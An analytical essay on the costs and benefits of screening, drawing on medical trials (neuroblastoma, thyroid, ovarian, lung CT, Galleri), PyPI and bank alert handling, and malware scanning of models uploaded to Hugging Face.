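The staffing figures assume that a reviewer who looks at a malicious model will recognise it. But people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task like checking luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did.

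Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in 2007 that many of these misses were slips. People get used to pressing "no", and sometimes press it just as they notice the target. When Fleck and Mitroff let volunteers correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that the effect persisted in more realistic baggage images even when people could correct themselves, so slips are probably only part of the explanation.

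Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans and colleagues added 50 X-rays with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 X-rays in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Wolfe and colleagues found that 125 newly trained airport security officers also detected more threats when threats were common.

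Reading code is a different task from searching an image, and nobody seems to have measured this effect in people who review AI models. But the conditions are similar, since a reviewer of static-scanner flags would see about 70 harmless models for each malicious one. If scanners caught all eight malicious models in 10,000 and reviewers dismissed 30% of them, only five or six would be removed.

A confirmatory test saves reviewers time and also helps them catch malicious models, because at least one in five of the models still flagged after it would be malicious. A platform could also mix known malicious models into the queue and tell reviewers when they miss one. The airport officers were better at finding rare threats just after a short session in which threats were common and they got feedback. The platform could also use the planted models to estimate how often its reviewers miss real ones.

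### How many false alarms PyPI will accept

PyPI's administrators have had to decide how many false alarms a small team can handle. When Duc-Ly Vu and colleagues interviewed them in 2023, the administrators considered even a 0.1% false-alarm rate too high. The malware scanners the researchers tested had rates between 15% and 97%. Adjusting the scanners to avoid most false alarms made them miss too much malware to be useful.

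PyPI received more than 3.9 million new files in 2025, or about 10,700 a day. A scanner that falsely flagged 0.1% of them would raise about 11 false alarms daily. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly four hours, or about half of one person's working day. A company with a dedicated review team could manage that easily, but it would be harder for a few administrators who also run the rest of the site.

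PyPI avoids this problem by relying on outside security companies and independent researchers, who scan new packages with their own tools, discard the false alarms and report the rest. PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, about six a day, and dealt with 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. The researchers are effectively a confirmatory test that PyPI doesn't pay for. But they choose what to look for and can stop at any time, and PyPI has no record of the false alarms they discarded or the malware they missed.

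### Passing the work to investigators

A screening program can also pass its false alarms on to someone else. American banks use software to search for signs of money laundering, and their staff review the alerts and report suspicious customers to the government. Around 2017, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed some of them. According to wildetruth's *The Firm's Bayes Problem*, these banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 reports, and law enforcement had followed up on a median of 4% of the reports. If law enforcement followed up on 4% of all the reports, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up.

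These figures show that banks sent far more reports than investigators visibly used. They do not establish the blog post's conclusion that 90–95% of the people the banks flagged were probably innocent. Investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank, and they may ignore a report of a real crime for lack of time. The banks' lobby group also has an interest in showing that the system is wasteful.

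The cost rule helps explain why. A bank can face a large fine for failing to report a suspicious customer but pays almost nothing for reporting an innocent one, so its best threshold is close to zero. The burden of false alarms falls on investigators and innocent customers.

Scans of AI training data have caused a similar problem in child protection. American technology companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. NCMEC received about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned data collected to train its models.

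NCMEC told Bloomberg it could not act on Amazon's reports because they did not say where the material had come from. Amazon said it did not have those details and would rather report too much than miss a case. Its scans had a clear benefit because they let Amazon remove the material before training, but a report that no investigator can use adds very little to that benefit.

A platform should set its reporting threshold using the recipient's costs as well as its own. If police need ten hours to investigate each report, an extra hour of review per report saves time overall when it weeds out more than one report in ten. Each report should include what an investigator needs to act, such as the account details, the upload history and a copy of the evidence. The platform should also ask investigators which of its earlier reports were useful.

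## Finding out whether screening reduces harm: the medical record

A screen can find many true cases and raise few false alarms without making people safer. About half of the positive results from Galleri, a new blood test for cancer, are correct, yet a trial with 142,000 people found no reduction in advanced cancers. A screen can also reduce harm despite many false alarms. CT scans for heavy smokers saved lives in an American trial, even though 96% of positive results were false alarms. To learn whether a screen reduces harm, researchers have to compare the harm in a group that gets it with the harm in a similar group that doesn't.

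### Why survival figures mislead

Doctors often measure progress against cancer by five-year survival, the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. Screening tends to raise this figure even when it saves nobody.

One reason is lead-time bias, which arises because survival is measured from diagnosis and screening makes diagnosis earlier. Suppose 100 people have a cancer that causes symptoms at age 66 and kills them at 69, regardless of treatment. Without screening, they live for three years after diagnosis, so five-year survival is 0%. If a screen finds the same cancers at 62, they live for seven years after diagnosis, so five-year survival is 100%. Everyone still dies at 69, after four more years as a cancer patient.

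Length bias arises because slow-growing cancers take longer to cause symptoms, which gives a screen more time to find them. Suppose 100 people a year develop a fast cancer that is detectable for six months before symptoms appear and kills 70 of them. Another 100 develop a slow cancer that is detectable for four years and kills 10. On any given day, about 50 people have a detectable fast cancer and 400 have a detectable slow one. If a screen found all 450, about 17% of them would die of their cancer, compared with 40% of patients who come to a doctor with symptoms. The screen would appear to prevent many deaths even if early treatment made no difference.

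Overdiagnosis is the extreme case, in which the cancer would never have caused symptoms. Suppose 100 people a year are ill enough to get a diagnosis and 60 of them die, so survival is 40%. A screen then finds 200 more cancers, all harmless. The same 60 people die, but survival rises to 80% because 300 people now have a diagnosis. The 200 people with harmless cancers may believe that screening saved them, and doctors can't determine whether any particular patient is one of them.

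All these errors come from counting only people with a diagnosis. A randomised trial avoids them by randomly assigning people to screening or usual care and counting deaths among everyone in each group. It can also reveal overdiagnosis. The screened group should have more cancers diagnosed at first, but if screening is only finding them early, the unscreened group will catch up over the following years. If it never catches up, the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed without screening.

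### Cancers that would have done no harm

Neuroblastoma is a cancer of nerve tissue that mostly affects small children. Most of these tumours release chemicals that show up in urine, and in 1973 the Japanese city of Kyoto began testing six-month-old babies for them. *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening* (Katanoda, 2016) reports that survival among the city's neuroblastoma patients rose from 17.1% to 72.2% after screening began. Japan extended the programme nationwide in the mid-1980s. *Effectiveness of Nationwide Screening Program for Neuroblastoma in Japan* reports that by 1997 the programme was testing 1.04 million babies a year, or 87% of the country's babies.

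Either a real improvement or massive overdiagnosis could have produced that rise in survival. It was hard to find out which, because the disease kills only about four children in every 100,000. If a trial had a million children in each group and screening prevented a quarter of the deaths, there would be about 30 deaths in the screened group and 40 in the unscreened group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Is neuroblastoma screening evaluation needed and feasible?* (Estève, Parker and colleagues, 1995) estimated that a proper study of screening at a later age would have to recruit half a million children a year for five to seven years, and follow as many unscreened children.

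Researchers in Quebec and Germany ran studies on roughly that scale and published their results together in 2002. Neither study was randomised. Quebec had to advertise the screening to the whole province, so the researchers compared its children with children elsewhere in North America. The German researchers offered the test in six states and used the other ten for comparison.

| | Quebec | Germany |
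|---|---|---|
| Births | 1989–1994 | 1994–1999 |
| Age at test | 3 weeks and 6 months | 1 year |
| Took part | 91% and 74% | 61% |
| Effect on diagnoses | 118 cases, 54.5 expected | About doubled |
| Deaths per 100,000, screened area | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Deaths per 100,000, comparison areas | 3.3 to 5.3 | 3.8 |

The figures come from *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines* (2021) by Woods, who led the Quebec study. Both screens doubled the number of diagnoses without reducing advanced disease or deaths. Tests on tumour samples showed that screening had mostly found tumours that would have disappeared on their own or responded to mild treatment. Dangerous tumours often released no detectable chemicals, grew too fast for the screen to catch, or resisted treatment even when small.

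Some children died because of the extra diagnoses. The German screen found 149 cases, and three of those children died of complications of their treatment, according to Science News' *No benefit from screening*. The screen also missed 55 cases, and 14 of those children died.

Japan's health ministry convened a committee in May 2003, which recommended within three months that the programme stop. A study funded by the ministry did find 72% fewer neuroblastoma deaths among children who took part than among those who didn't. But the 10% of children who missed the test may have been less healthy to begin with. The researchers wanted to check this by comparing deaths from all causes, but the ministry refused them access to the death certificates. Katanoda reports that deaths in Osaka did not rise after screening ended, which is evidence that stopping was right.

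South Korea overdiagnosed adults on a much larger scale. Its national cancer programme, which began in 1999, did not cover the thyroid, but clinics sold thyroid ultrasound scans as an extra for about $30 to $50. Hyeong Sik Ahn, Hyun Jung Kim and Gilbert Welch reported in 2014 that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses in 2011 was 15 times the 1993 rate. More than 40,000 people received the diagnosis in 2011. Thyroid cancer was killing 300 to 400 Koreans a year, and the death rate had hardly changed.

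Autopsies suggest that about a third of adults have a tiny thyroid cancer, so a sensitive scan will find many if enough people are scanned. Nearly all the Korean patients had treatment, usually surgery, after which most needed hormone tablets for life. Insurance records showed that 11% of surgical patients developed a disorder that lowers blood calcium, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. If those rates applied to all 40,000 people diagnosed in one year, about 4,400 developed the calcium disorder and 800 had a paralysed vocal cord.

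The apparent epidemic was probably a result of screening. Diagnoses were most common in the regions where the most people had scans. Thyroid operations also fell by about a third within a year after a group of doctors publicised the problem in 2014, which would be unlikely if the epidemic were real. Nobody had run a trial, however, so a real epidemic could in principle have coincided with much better treatment.

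### Earlier diagnosis without fewer deaths

Ovarian cancer usually causes no clear symptoms until it has spread, so it seems a natural target for screening. The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS) recruited more than 200,000 postmenopausal women aged 50 to 74. It offered a quarter of them an annual blood test and another quarter an annual ultrasound scan, while the other half received no screening.

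The blood-test group was screened in two stages. A laboratory measured CA125, a protein that many ovarian tumours release, and software estimated each woman's risk from how her level changed over time instead of using a single cut-off. Women at intermediate risk repeated the blood test after three months. Only those at high risk had an ultrasound, and they had surgery only if doctors were still worried.

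Usha Menon and colleagues published the final results in 2021, after following the women for about 16 years.

| | Blood test, then ultrasound | Ultrasound | No screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50,625 | 50,623 | 101,314 |
| Developed ovarian cancer | 522 (1.0%) | 517 (1.0%) | 1,016 (1.0%) |
| Died of ovarian cancer | 296 (0.58%) | 291 (0.57%) | 619 (0.61%) |

Compared with no screening, the two-stage screen found 47% more cancers at stage I, when they are still confined to the ovaries, and 25% fewer at stage IV, when they have spread to distant organs. But any difference in deaths was small enough to be due to chance. Overdiagnosis can't explain this, since the same share of women in all three groups were diagnosed with cancer. The screen found some cancers earlier, but apparently not early enough for treatment to change the number of deaths.

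An interim analysis in 2015 had given more hopeful results. It found 15% fewer deaths in the two-stage group, though this could have been due to chance. When the researchers left out women who probably already had cancer when they joined, the reduction rose to 20%, and it seemed to grow with time. Many people expected a clear benefit to emerge, but none had after another five years of follow-up.

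### Screening the wrong people

In January 1988 Illinois began requiring couples to take HIV tests before they could marry. Bernard Turnock and Chester Kelly reported in 1989 that 70,846 people applied for marriage licences in the first six months and eight tested positive. The tests cost about $35 each, or $2.5 million in total, which is $312,000 per case found.

Hardly anyone in the group was infected, so the state was buying nearly 9,000 tests for each case it found. At a clinic where 1% of patients had HIV, the same tests would have cost about $3,500 per case. Half of the people who tested positive acknowledged past risky behaviour, so a doctor could have known to test them just by asking.

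Couples could also easily avoid the test. Illinois issued 22.5% fewer marriage licences, while neighbouring states issued significantly more to Illinois residents. Anyone who suspected they were infected had an extra reason to marry elsewhere, though nobody knows how many did. In 1988, doctors also had no treatment known to help people without symptoms. Illinois repealed the law in 1989.

### Organised cervical screening in England

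English doctors began offering smear tests in the 1960s to find abnormal cells in the cervix that might turn into cancer. But they mostly tested women who happened to visit a clinic. Many older women were never tested, and follow-up of abnormal results was unreliable. From 1971 to the mid-1980s, the rate of invasive cervical cancer stayed between 14 and 16 per 100,000 women a year.

In 1988 the National Health Service (NHS) began using a computerised register to invite every woman aged 20 to 64 for cervical screening at least once every five years. It also introduced quality control for laboratories and checks that women with abnormal results got further care. From 1990 it paid extra to family doctors who tested enough of their patients. Mike Quinn and colleagues reported in 1999 that the share of women with an up-to-date test rose from 42% in 1988 to 85% in 1994. By 1995 the cervical cancer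 rate had fallen by about 35%, to 10 per 100,000.

The test had barely changed, so if screening caused the improvement, it must have done so mostly through changes in how it was organised. A before-and-after comparison can't prove that screening was the cause, and deaths among older women were already falling for other reasons. The evidence from younger women is more convincing. Julian Peto and colleagues found that deaths among women under 35 in England and Wales tripled between 1967 and 1987, and that this rise reversed after organised screening began.

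Unlike thyroid screening, which multiplied diagnoses, cervical screening reduced the number of invasive cancers, because doctors can remove abnormal cells before they become cancer. But cervical screening still leads to a lot of unnecessary treatment. Using records from Bristol, Angela Raffle and colleagues estimated in 2003 that 1,000 women need screening for 35 years to prevent one death. Over that time, more than 150 of them get an abnormal result, more than 80 go for further investigation and more than 50 have treatment. Most of those treated would never have developed cancer. The treatment is usually a short outpatient procedure, though it can make premature birth more likely in a later pregnancy.

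### CT scans for heavy smokers

The US National Lung Screening Trial recruited 53,454 people aged 55 to 74 who had smoked the equivalent of at least a pack a day for 30 years and still smoked or had quit within the past 15 years. Half had a low-dose CT scan once a year for three years, and the other half had chest X-rays.

CT scans show many small spots on the lungs, most of them harmless. Doctors in the trial called 18,146 scans positive, but only 649 of those led to a diagnosis of lung cancer, a PPV of 3.6%. Even so, lung cancer killed 356 people in the CT group and 443 in the X-ray group, according to the trial's 2011 report. The death rate from lung cancer was 20% lower with CT.

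The trial initially recorded 1,060 lung cancers in the CT group and 941 in the X-ray group, which suggested some overdiagnosis. After about 11 years the totals were nearly equal, at 1,701 and 1,681, so most of the extra cancers had been real ones found early.

The low PPV was partly avoidable. In NELSON, a Dutch and Belgian trial that reported in 2020, doctors measured the volume of each spot and repeated unclear scans after a few months to see whether the spot had grown. They called a screen positive only after this follow-up. About 44% of positive results were cancer, and lung cancer deaths among men were 24% lower after ten years.

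### The dispute over NHS-Galleri

Most cancers have no recommended screening test. Galleri, a blood test made by the American company GRAIL, looks for chemical patterns on fragments of DNA that many kinds of tumour shed into the blood, and predicts where the tumour is. The NHS-Galleri trial, which GRAIL paid for, took blood from 142,250 people in England up to three times, a year apart. The laboratory tested the samples from a randomly chosen half of the participants and stored the rest.

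Galleri performed well as a test in some respects. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reported results for each round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 37.2% | 27.1% | 26.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.44% | 0.40% | 0.50% |
| Likelihood ratio | 85 | 67 | 54 |
| PPV | 58.0% | 50.4% | 45.8% |

About 1.5% of participants were diagnosed with cancer in the year after each test, a share that hardly changed between rounds. The PPV fell mainly because sensitivity fell. The first round had already found many of the easily detected cancers, including some that had probably been there for years.

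The trial mainly tested whether screening would reduce stage III and IV cancers of 12 types that cause most cancer deaths. Its designers hoped for a reduction of about 20%. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found no reduction.

| | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71,122 | 71,128 |
| Diagnosed with any cancer | 3,637 | 3,400 |
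| Cancer found by any screening test | 1,173 | 290 |
| Stage III or IV, 12 types (main result) | 706 | 688 |
| Stage III, 12 types | 360 | 287 |
| Stage IV, 12 types | 341 | 394 |

The main result is a 3% increase, and the data are compatible with anything from an 8% reduction to a 14% increase. The separate counts for stages III and IV don't quite add up to the main result because Sasieni and colleagues classified people with more than one cancer differently.

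Supporters of the test emphasise other results. GRAIL claims in *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026) that the test found four to seven times more cancers than standard care alone. That figure counts only cancers found by screening. Doctors in England diagnosed most of the comparison group's cancers by other routes, and the tested group had only 7% more cancers in total. Those extra cancers could be early finds or overdiagnosis, and the trial can't yet show which.

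The fall in stage IV cancers is the best argument for the test. The trial's own website, NHS-Galleri, reports 9% fewer in the first round, 22% fewer in the second and 26% fewer in the third. Charles Swanton, who helped lead the trial, calls the reduction clinically meaningful because stage IV cancer is much harder to cure. Emergency diagnoses, which tend to go badly for patients, also fell by 21%. Sasieni and colleagues suggest that many of the extra stage III cancers would otherwise have turned up later at stage IV. That could explain most of them but not all, because the tested group had 73 more stage III cancers and only 53 fewer at stage IV.

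Over the whole Galleri trial, screening reduced stage IV cancers by 14%, though the true reduction could be as small as zero. In UKCTOCS, screening reduced stage IV ovarian cancer by more than that but saved no measurable number of lives. UKCTOCS also had a promising trend, which disappeared with longer follow-up. Galleri's trend may continue, because it covers different cancers, some of which respond better to early treatment, but the ovarian trial is a good reason to wait for data on deaths.

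Scientists who commented on the results in May disagreed mostly about emphasis. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from Grail on full results*, Nitzan Rosenfeld of the Barts Cancer Institute welcomed the PPV, noting that only 6% of people urgently referred by English doctors for suspected cancer have it. He added that a trial designed to measure deaths would take nearly two decades, and that the test would probably be obsolete by then. Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research objected that GRAIL's press release led with a secondary result when the main one had failed. He saw no basis for screening the whole population.

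An editorial published with the results in September gave "an unambiguous 'no'" to the question of whether the test was ready for population-wide screening (quoted in Levin-Scherz's *Grail multicancer early detection test* (2026)). The next day, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 10–0 that the test was safe, 6–4 that it was effective and 7–2 that its benefits outweighed its risks. However, they refused to describe it as a test for "early detection", and one who voted in favour called his yes "hopeful rather than an accurate one", according to ABC News' *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026). One member changed his vote twice, according to McGill University's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* In October, Anthony Letai, who runs the US National Cancer Institute, said the data did not support widespread use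 (The Cancer Letter's *Letai* (2026)).

The FDA decides whether a company may market a test to people who want it, while a health service decides whether to offer it to millions who never asked for it, so these verdicts conflict less than they seem to. The health service needs much stronger evidence of benefit, because the harms also fall on people who would have been fine without the test.

One possible harm is false reassurance, where people ignore symptoms because they screened negative. Galleri missed about 70% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year. A negative result lowered a participant's chance of being diagnosed in that time only from about 1.5% to 1.1%. The trial could not measure the effect on behaviour because participants were never told about negative results.

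Screening may also harm people who never took the test. *Cancer Diagnostic Delay Rates Associated With a Population-Based Screening Trial* (2026) compared the eight English regions that took part in the trial with the 13 that didn't. It looked at patients whom doctors had referred for suspected lung, head and neck, or upper digestive cancers. In the trial's first six months, the share who waited more than 28 days for an answer rose by 3.4 percentage points relative to the other regions. The gap was 4.8 points in the next six months and then faded.

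Positive Galleri results can hardly have caused all 3.4 points. If the eight regions had their proportionate share of referrals, that is about 3,500 delayed patients in six months, and the trial's first round produced only 722 positives. Referrals also rose, so publicity may have led other people to see their doctors, or the regions may have differed in some other way.

Sasieni and colleagues plan to analyse deaths three and six years after the final visits, but the trial is probably too small to settle the question. On 4 November 2026, the British government announced another trial of cancer blood tests (Department of Health and Social Care, *New NHS blood test trial to help spot cancers earlier*, 2026). It will test patients who have gone to their doctors with vague symptoms (Good News For The UK, *NHS launches trial of blood test designed to detect hard-to-diagnose cancers*, 2026). Cancer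 is more common among these patients than in the general population, and they need investigating anyway.

### When a low PPV is tolerable

PPV is a poor guide to which of these screens worked. One neuroblastoma programme had a PPV of 52%, the same as Galleri's over all three rounds, according to a page from the American health insurer Cigna. Screening in the American CT trial had a PPV of 3.6% but reduced deaths.

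That trial could produce so many false alarms and still do more good than harm because doctors usually settled a positive result with another scan. It produced 17,497 false alarms and prevented 87 deaths, or about 200 false alarms for each death prevented. If every false alarm had led to an operation, and one in 200 of those operations had killed the patient, the operations would have caused about as many deaths as the screening prevented. In fact, six people in the CT group who did not have lung cancer died within 60 days of an invasive test, and the test may not have caused those deaths.

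Ovarian screening had no such easy final step, because doctors could only be sure by operating. For each cancer that the two-stage screen found, about two women had surgery that revealed no cancer, compared with about ten for ultrasound alone. Roughly 3% of the women who had unnecessary surgery suffered a major complication. Even two unnecessary operations per cancer are too many when finding the cancer doesn't save lives.

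Early action must also work better than later action. Removing abnormal cells from the cervix prevents cancer, so 50 treatments for each death prevented can be reasonable. Screening infants for neuroblastoma did not measurably reduce deaths, so the same number of treatments would be indefensible there.

Even an effective screen can do more harm than good in people at low risk. Stephanie Kovalchik and colleagues divided the participants in the American CT trial into five equal groups by their predicted risk of dying from lung cancer.

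| | Lowest-risk fifth | Highest-risk fifth |
|---|---|---|
| People screened per death prevented | 5,276 | 161 |
| People with a false alarm per death prevented | 1,648 | 65 |

These figures imply that false alarms were more common in the highest-risk group, affecting about 40% of people, compared with 31% in the lowest. The scans still did far more good in the highest-risk group because there were many more deaths to prevent. All the participants were heavy smokers, so the ratio would be even worse for people who had never smoked.

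## Deciding whether to start, change or stop a screen

A screen is worth running if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm and expense it causes:

cases caught × harm averted per catch > false alarms × harm per false alarm + cost of scanning + cost of review

Dividing the right-hand side by the number of cases caught gives the break-even value, the harm each catch must avert for the screen to be worth running.

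### The break-even calculation

Ali and Case ran four static scanners on 10,000 models and found eight malicious models, along with 557 false alarms. A screen like this is worth running only if catching one malicious model justifies about 70 false alarms and the cost of the work. If each flag takes 20 minutes to review, all 565 take 188 hours, or about 24 hours per malicious model caught.

Suppose a false alarm does $20 of harm to an uploader, whose model carries a warning label until someone reviews it. A reviewer costs $60 an hour and a machine $1 an hour. The table compares the results with and without running ModelShield, the runtime test, before review. It uses the pessimistic estimate that 18 false alarms would remain after that test.

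| Per 10,000 models | Static scanners, then reviewers | With a runtime test before the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious models caught | 8 | 5 |
| False alarms | 557 | 18 |
| Reviewer-hours per catch | 24 | 1.5 |
| Harm to innocent uploaders | $11,140 | $360 |
| Cost of review | $11,300 | $460 |
| Cost of scanning | $35 | $38 |
| Harm each catch must avert | $2,800 | $170 |

The $20 figure is the least well supported of these, because nobody has measured what a wrong label costs an uploader. If that cost were $200, the break-even values would rise to about $15,300 and $820, so the runtime test would still make the screen far cheaper per catch.

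Reviewing only the flags that the runtime test confirmed misses three malicious models. To find them, reviewers would have to check the other 542 flags, and each extra catch would take 60 hours and cost $7,200. The average cost per catch is only $2,800 because it also includes the five cheap catches among the confirmed flags.

Two of the three models crashed during the runtime test. If one in ten harmless flagged models also crashes, reviewing only the models that crashed would find those two in about nine hours and for $1,100 each. The third model only read a sensitive file. Finding it would take another 162 hours, and it might not meet the case definition.

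Most malicious uploads are demonstrations that harm nobody. Of the 146 that ModelShield found on Hugging Face, four were real-world malware. If only those four do damage, the break-even values per real attack are about 36 times higher, roughly $100,000 without the runtime test and $6,300 with it.

### How much harm a catch averts

The harm averted by catching a real attack is the number of downloads prevented, times the share of downloads that create a victim, times the loss per victim.

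One of the attacks that Ali and Case found gave a stranger control of the victim's computer. It was downloaded 108 times in the three days before they detected it, and Hugging Face then removed it within two days. A screen that caught it at upload would have prevented all 108 downloads and any later ones. If each victim lost $10,000, a screen with a runtime test would break even on such an attack if one in 170 downloads led to a victim. Without the runtime test, the screen would break even if about one in ten did.

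One in ten is probably too optimistic, because downloads greatly overstate victims. Another of the real attacks had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload. So many people are unlikely to have found an obscure new model that quickly, so most of the downloads were probably automated. The five malicious models that Düzgün found had 2,428 downloads between them. In the larger of the two campaigns behind them, the malware did nothing unless a Windows user ran a command that the model printed, so the true number of victims could be a handful.

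A single download can also expose many people if a developer builds the model into a product. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI had flagged. It found 185 software packages from projects that refer to these models, and most of the packages were ready-to-run container images. People who install such a package do not appear in the model's download count.

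The average attack also gets far more downloads than the typical one. At the rate ModelShield found them, Hugging Face would receive about 13 real attacks a year. If 12 had 108 downloads each and one had 200,000, like the fake OpenAI privacy tool of May 2026, the average would be about 15,500. A platform should calculate the break-even value with and without such a case, but count the case only if the screen would have caught it. Hugging Face's scanners, for example, did not keep the fake tool off the trending list.

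### Harms that are harder to price

Hugging Face shows users the most severe label that any of its scanners gives. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded Keras models containing a layer that did nothing, and the site labelled them "Unsafe". The owner of such a model would have nothing to fix. People who depend on the site for their work may remove a useful feature from a model to get rid of a false label.

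Many developers ignore the labels. Of the 16,977 flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues traced, 3,757 (22%) appeared in public code, across 5,040 projects. One had more than 655,000 downloads. In the code they analysed, they found no attempt to verify where a model came from, and some developers had switched off safeguards.

The 5,040 projects are not necessarily in danger. Protect AI flags code that could run, whatever its purpose, so many of the developers may have been right to ignore the warning, and some may have chosen the model before the warning was added. The most common model was one that Hugging Face made for automated checks. But the finding is a good reason to doubt that labels prevent much harm, because a program that fetches a model by name doesn't show anyone the web page with the warning. To stop such downloads, a platform has to block them or send the warning through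 the software that loads the model.

**Displacement.** Some of the people a screen blocks will upload to another site instead. If 60% of blocked attackers move to a site where they reach a third as many victims, a fifth of the harm the screen would have prevented still happens. Nobody seems to have measured this for model platforms, and ModelShield's sample from ModelScope was too small to show whether real attackers go there.

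When a site starts screening, malware is probably less likely to move to another site than models stripped of their refusals. An attacker needs victims who aren't looking for malware, and a smaller site has fewer of them. People who want a model without refusals will follow it to a new site, and many already get such models through Ollama, a separate download service. Innocent uploaders can move too, and if they choose a site with no screen, the people who download their models become less safe.

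**False reassurance.** With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues also uploaded malicious files to test whether the company's scanners would detect attacks on flaws that the researchers had already made public. Hugging Face labelled two of the files "Safe" because none of the scanners supported their format. One scanner reported "No issue" and another "not a model", when the accurate result would have been "not checked".

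People seem to trust these labels. The same researchers surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models, and 39 said they would be more comfortable loading a model from a site with built-in scanners. When asked about Keras, 44 worried about hidden code with its "safe mode" setting off, but only eight did with it on. Digregorio and colleagues had found several ways around that setting, and Google's security team told them not to rely on it for that level of protection. The researchers recruited their small sample partly through social media, and they asked about feelings instead of observing behaviour.

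False reassurance can cancel a screen's benefit by leading people to load more untrusted models. If a screen catches a share s of dangerous models, the risk per download falls to 1 − s of what it was, so total harm returns to its old level if people load 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as many untrusted models. With ModelShield's estimated sensitivity of 62.5%, they would have to load 2.7 times as many, which seems unlikely. For a hidden backdoor that the scanners detect only 5% of the time, an increase of just over 5% would be enough. A general label like "Safe" is therefore most harmful for the dangers that a platform is worst at finding. A label that listed what each scanner had checked and what it could not read would avoid much of this harm.

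### What else the money could buy

At 3,000 uploads a day, the static scanners with human review would cost about $2.5 million a year, including the harm to uploaders. With the runtime test, the total would fall to about $94,000. About half of the difference is harm that innocent uploaders would no longer suffer. The other half is reviewers' time, worth about $1.2 million a year, which a platform could spend on other ways of preventing the same attacks.

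The strongest alternative is to move models to file formats that cannot run code. This stops attacks that no scanner recognises and raises no flags to review. But it can leave some people unable to use their models, as has happened with restricted loaders, which reject 15% to 20% of harmless files. Adoption is also slow. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 24 models that other people had built from the flagged model with 655,000 downloads, and found that only four had switched to safetensors. A platform could speed this up by converting old weights itself and serving the converted copy by default.

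Safer formats still leave some risk. Digregorio and colleagues found that even a format based on plain data can be dangerous if the loader turns that data back into Python objects. A weights-only file avoids this but may come with separate code from the same unknown publisher. Düzgün's five models used GGUF, and loading a GGUF file normally runs no code.

Düzgün offers a related solution, a free tool that rebuilds a GGUF file without any hidden data and leaves the weights unchanged. A platform that rebuilt every upload this way wouldn't have to decide which files were malicious, so the rarity of attacks would not matter. It would need to check that rebuilding doesn't break legitimate models, since Düzgün reports only his own tests.

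Identity checks on new accounts look much less attractive. Suppose 1,000 people a day upload for the first time and each check costs $1, including the user's time. That is $365,000 a year, or $28,000 for each of the 13 real attacks if the checks stopped them all. They would miss some, because attackers can hijack or buy established accounts. Asking for identification only when someone appeals a suspension or wants a model to appear in search results would affect far fewer people.

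User reports cost the platform little, but they usually arrive after the harm. Users may also rarely report malware, since a person whose password is stolen may never connect the theft with a model. Reports work best when skilled outsiders actively look for attacks, as they do on the Python package site PyPI. A $5,000 reward for each confirmed attack would cost $65,000 a year at the current rate. The platform would pay no rewards for false alarms, though it would still have to check them.

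A fixed waiting period before release would delay about 3,000 harmless uploads a day to catch one attack every four weeks. If a three-day delay cost each uploader only $1, that would be $84,000 per attack. The delay would also miss some attacks. For example, the attacker behind the larger campaign that Düzgün found uploaded one model four days before activating the malware. A waiting period would have to restart whenever a file changed, and it would help only if someone examined the model in the meantime.

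Tying the delay to popularity would be better. About 86% of models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, so a platform could pause each model when it reached 200 and give it a longer runtime test on both Linux and Windows. Only about 430 of each day's 3,000 uploads would reach that point. The test would not protect the first 200 downloaders, but it could have stopped the fake privacy tool long before it reached 200,000 downloads.

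These figures suggest keeping an automated screen with a runtime test and spending the savings on safer formats, rewards and checks on popular models. They give little reason to have a large team review the flags from every static scanner.

### Reasons to screen even when the sum looks poor

A screen may plausibly deter attacks that never appear in its records, but its catch count can't show this, because a screen that deters every attacker and one that detects none of them both record zero catches. A platform could in principle apply a new scanner to a random half of accounts and compare the harm done by each half. With 13 real attacks a year, each half would account for six or seven if the scanner deterred no one, so detecting anything but a very large effect would take many years. Deterrence is also likely to be weakest against careful attackers, who can test their files on public scanners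 first.

The law may also require a platform to act. The EU's main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), requires them to deal with reports of illegal material but not to search everything users upload. When the European Commission said in July 2026 that it was examining allegations about Hugging Face and sexual images, it cited both the DSA and the AI Act (Brandstätter). The AI Act's ban on tools for making such images has since taken effect. Where the law requires a check, the useful comparison is between ways of meeting that requirement. A legal requirement does not justify adding a scanner that finds none of the material the law covers.

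The most difficult argument concerns catastrophes. Suppose a single malicious upload could do $10 billion of damage, for instance by spreading through many companies' systems. The yearly benefit of a screen is then the yearly chance of such an upload, times the share of such uploads the screen would stop, times $10 billion.

| Chance of a catastrophic upload in a year | Benefit if the screen would stop 50% | Benefit if it would stop 5% |
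|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 million | $500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 |

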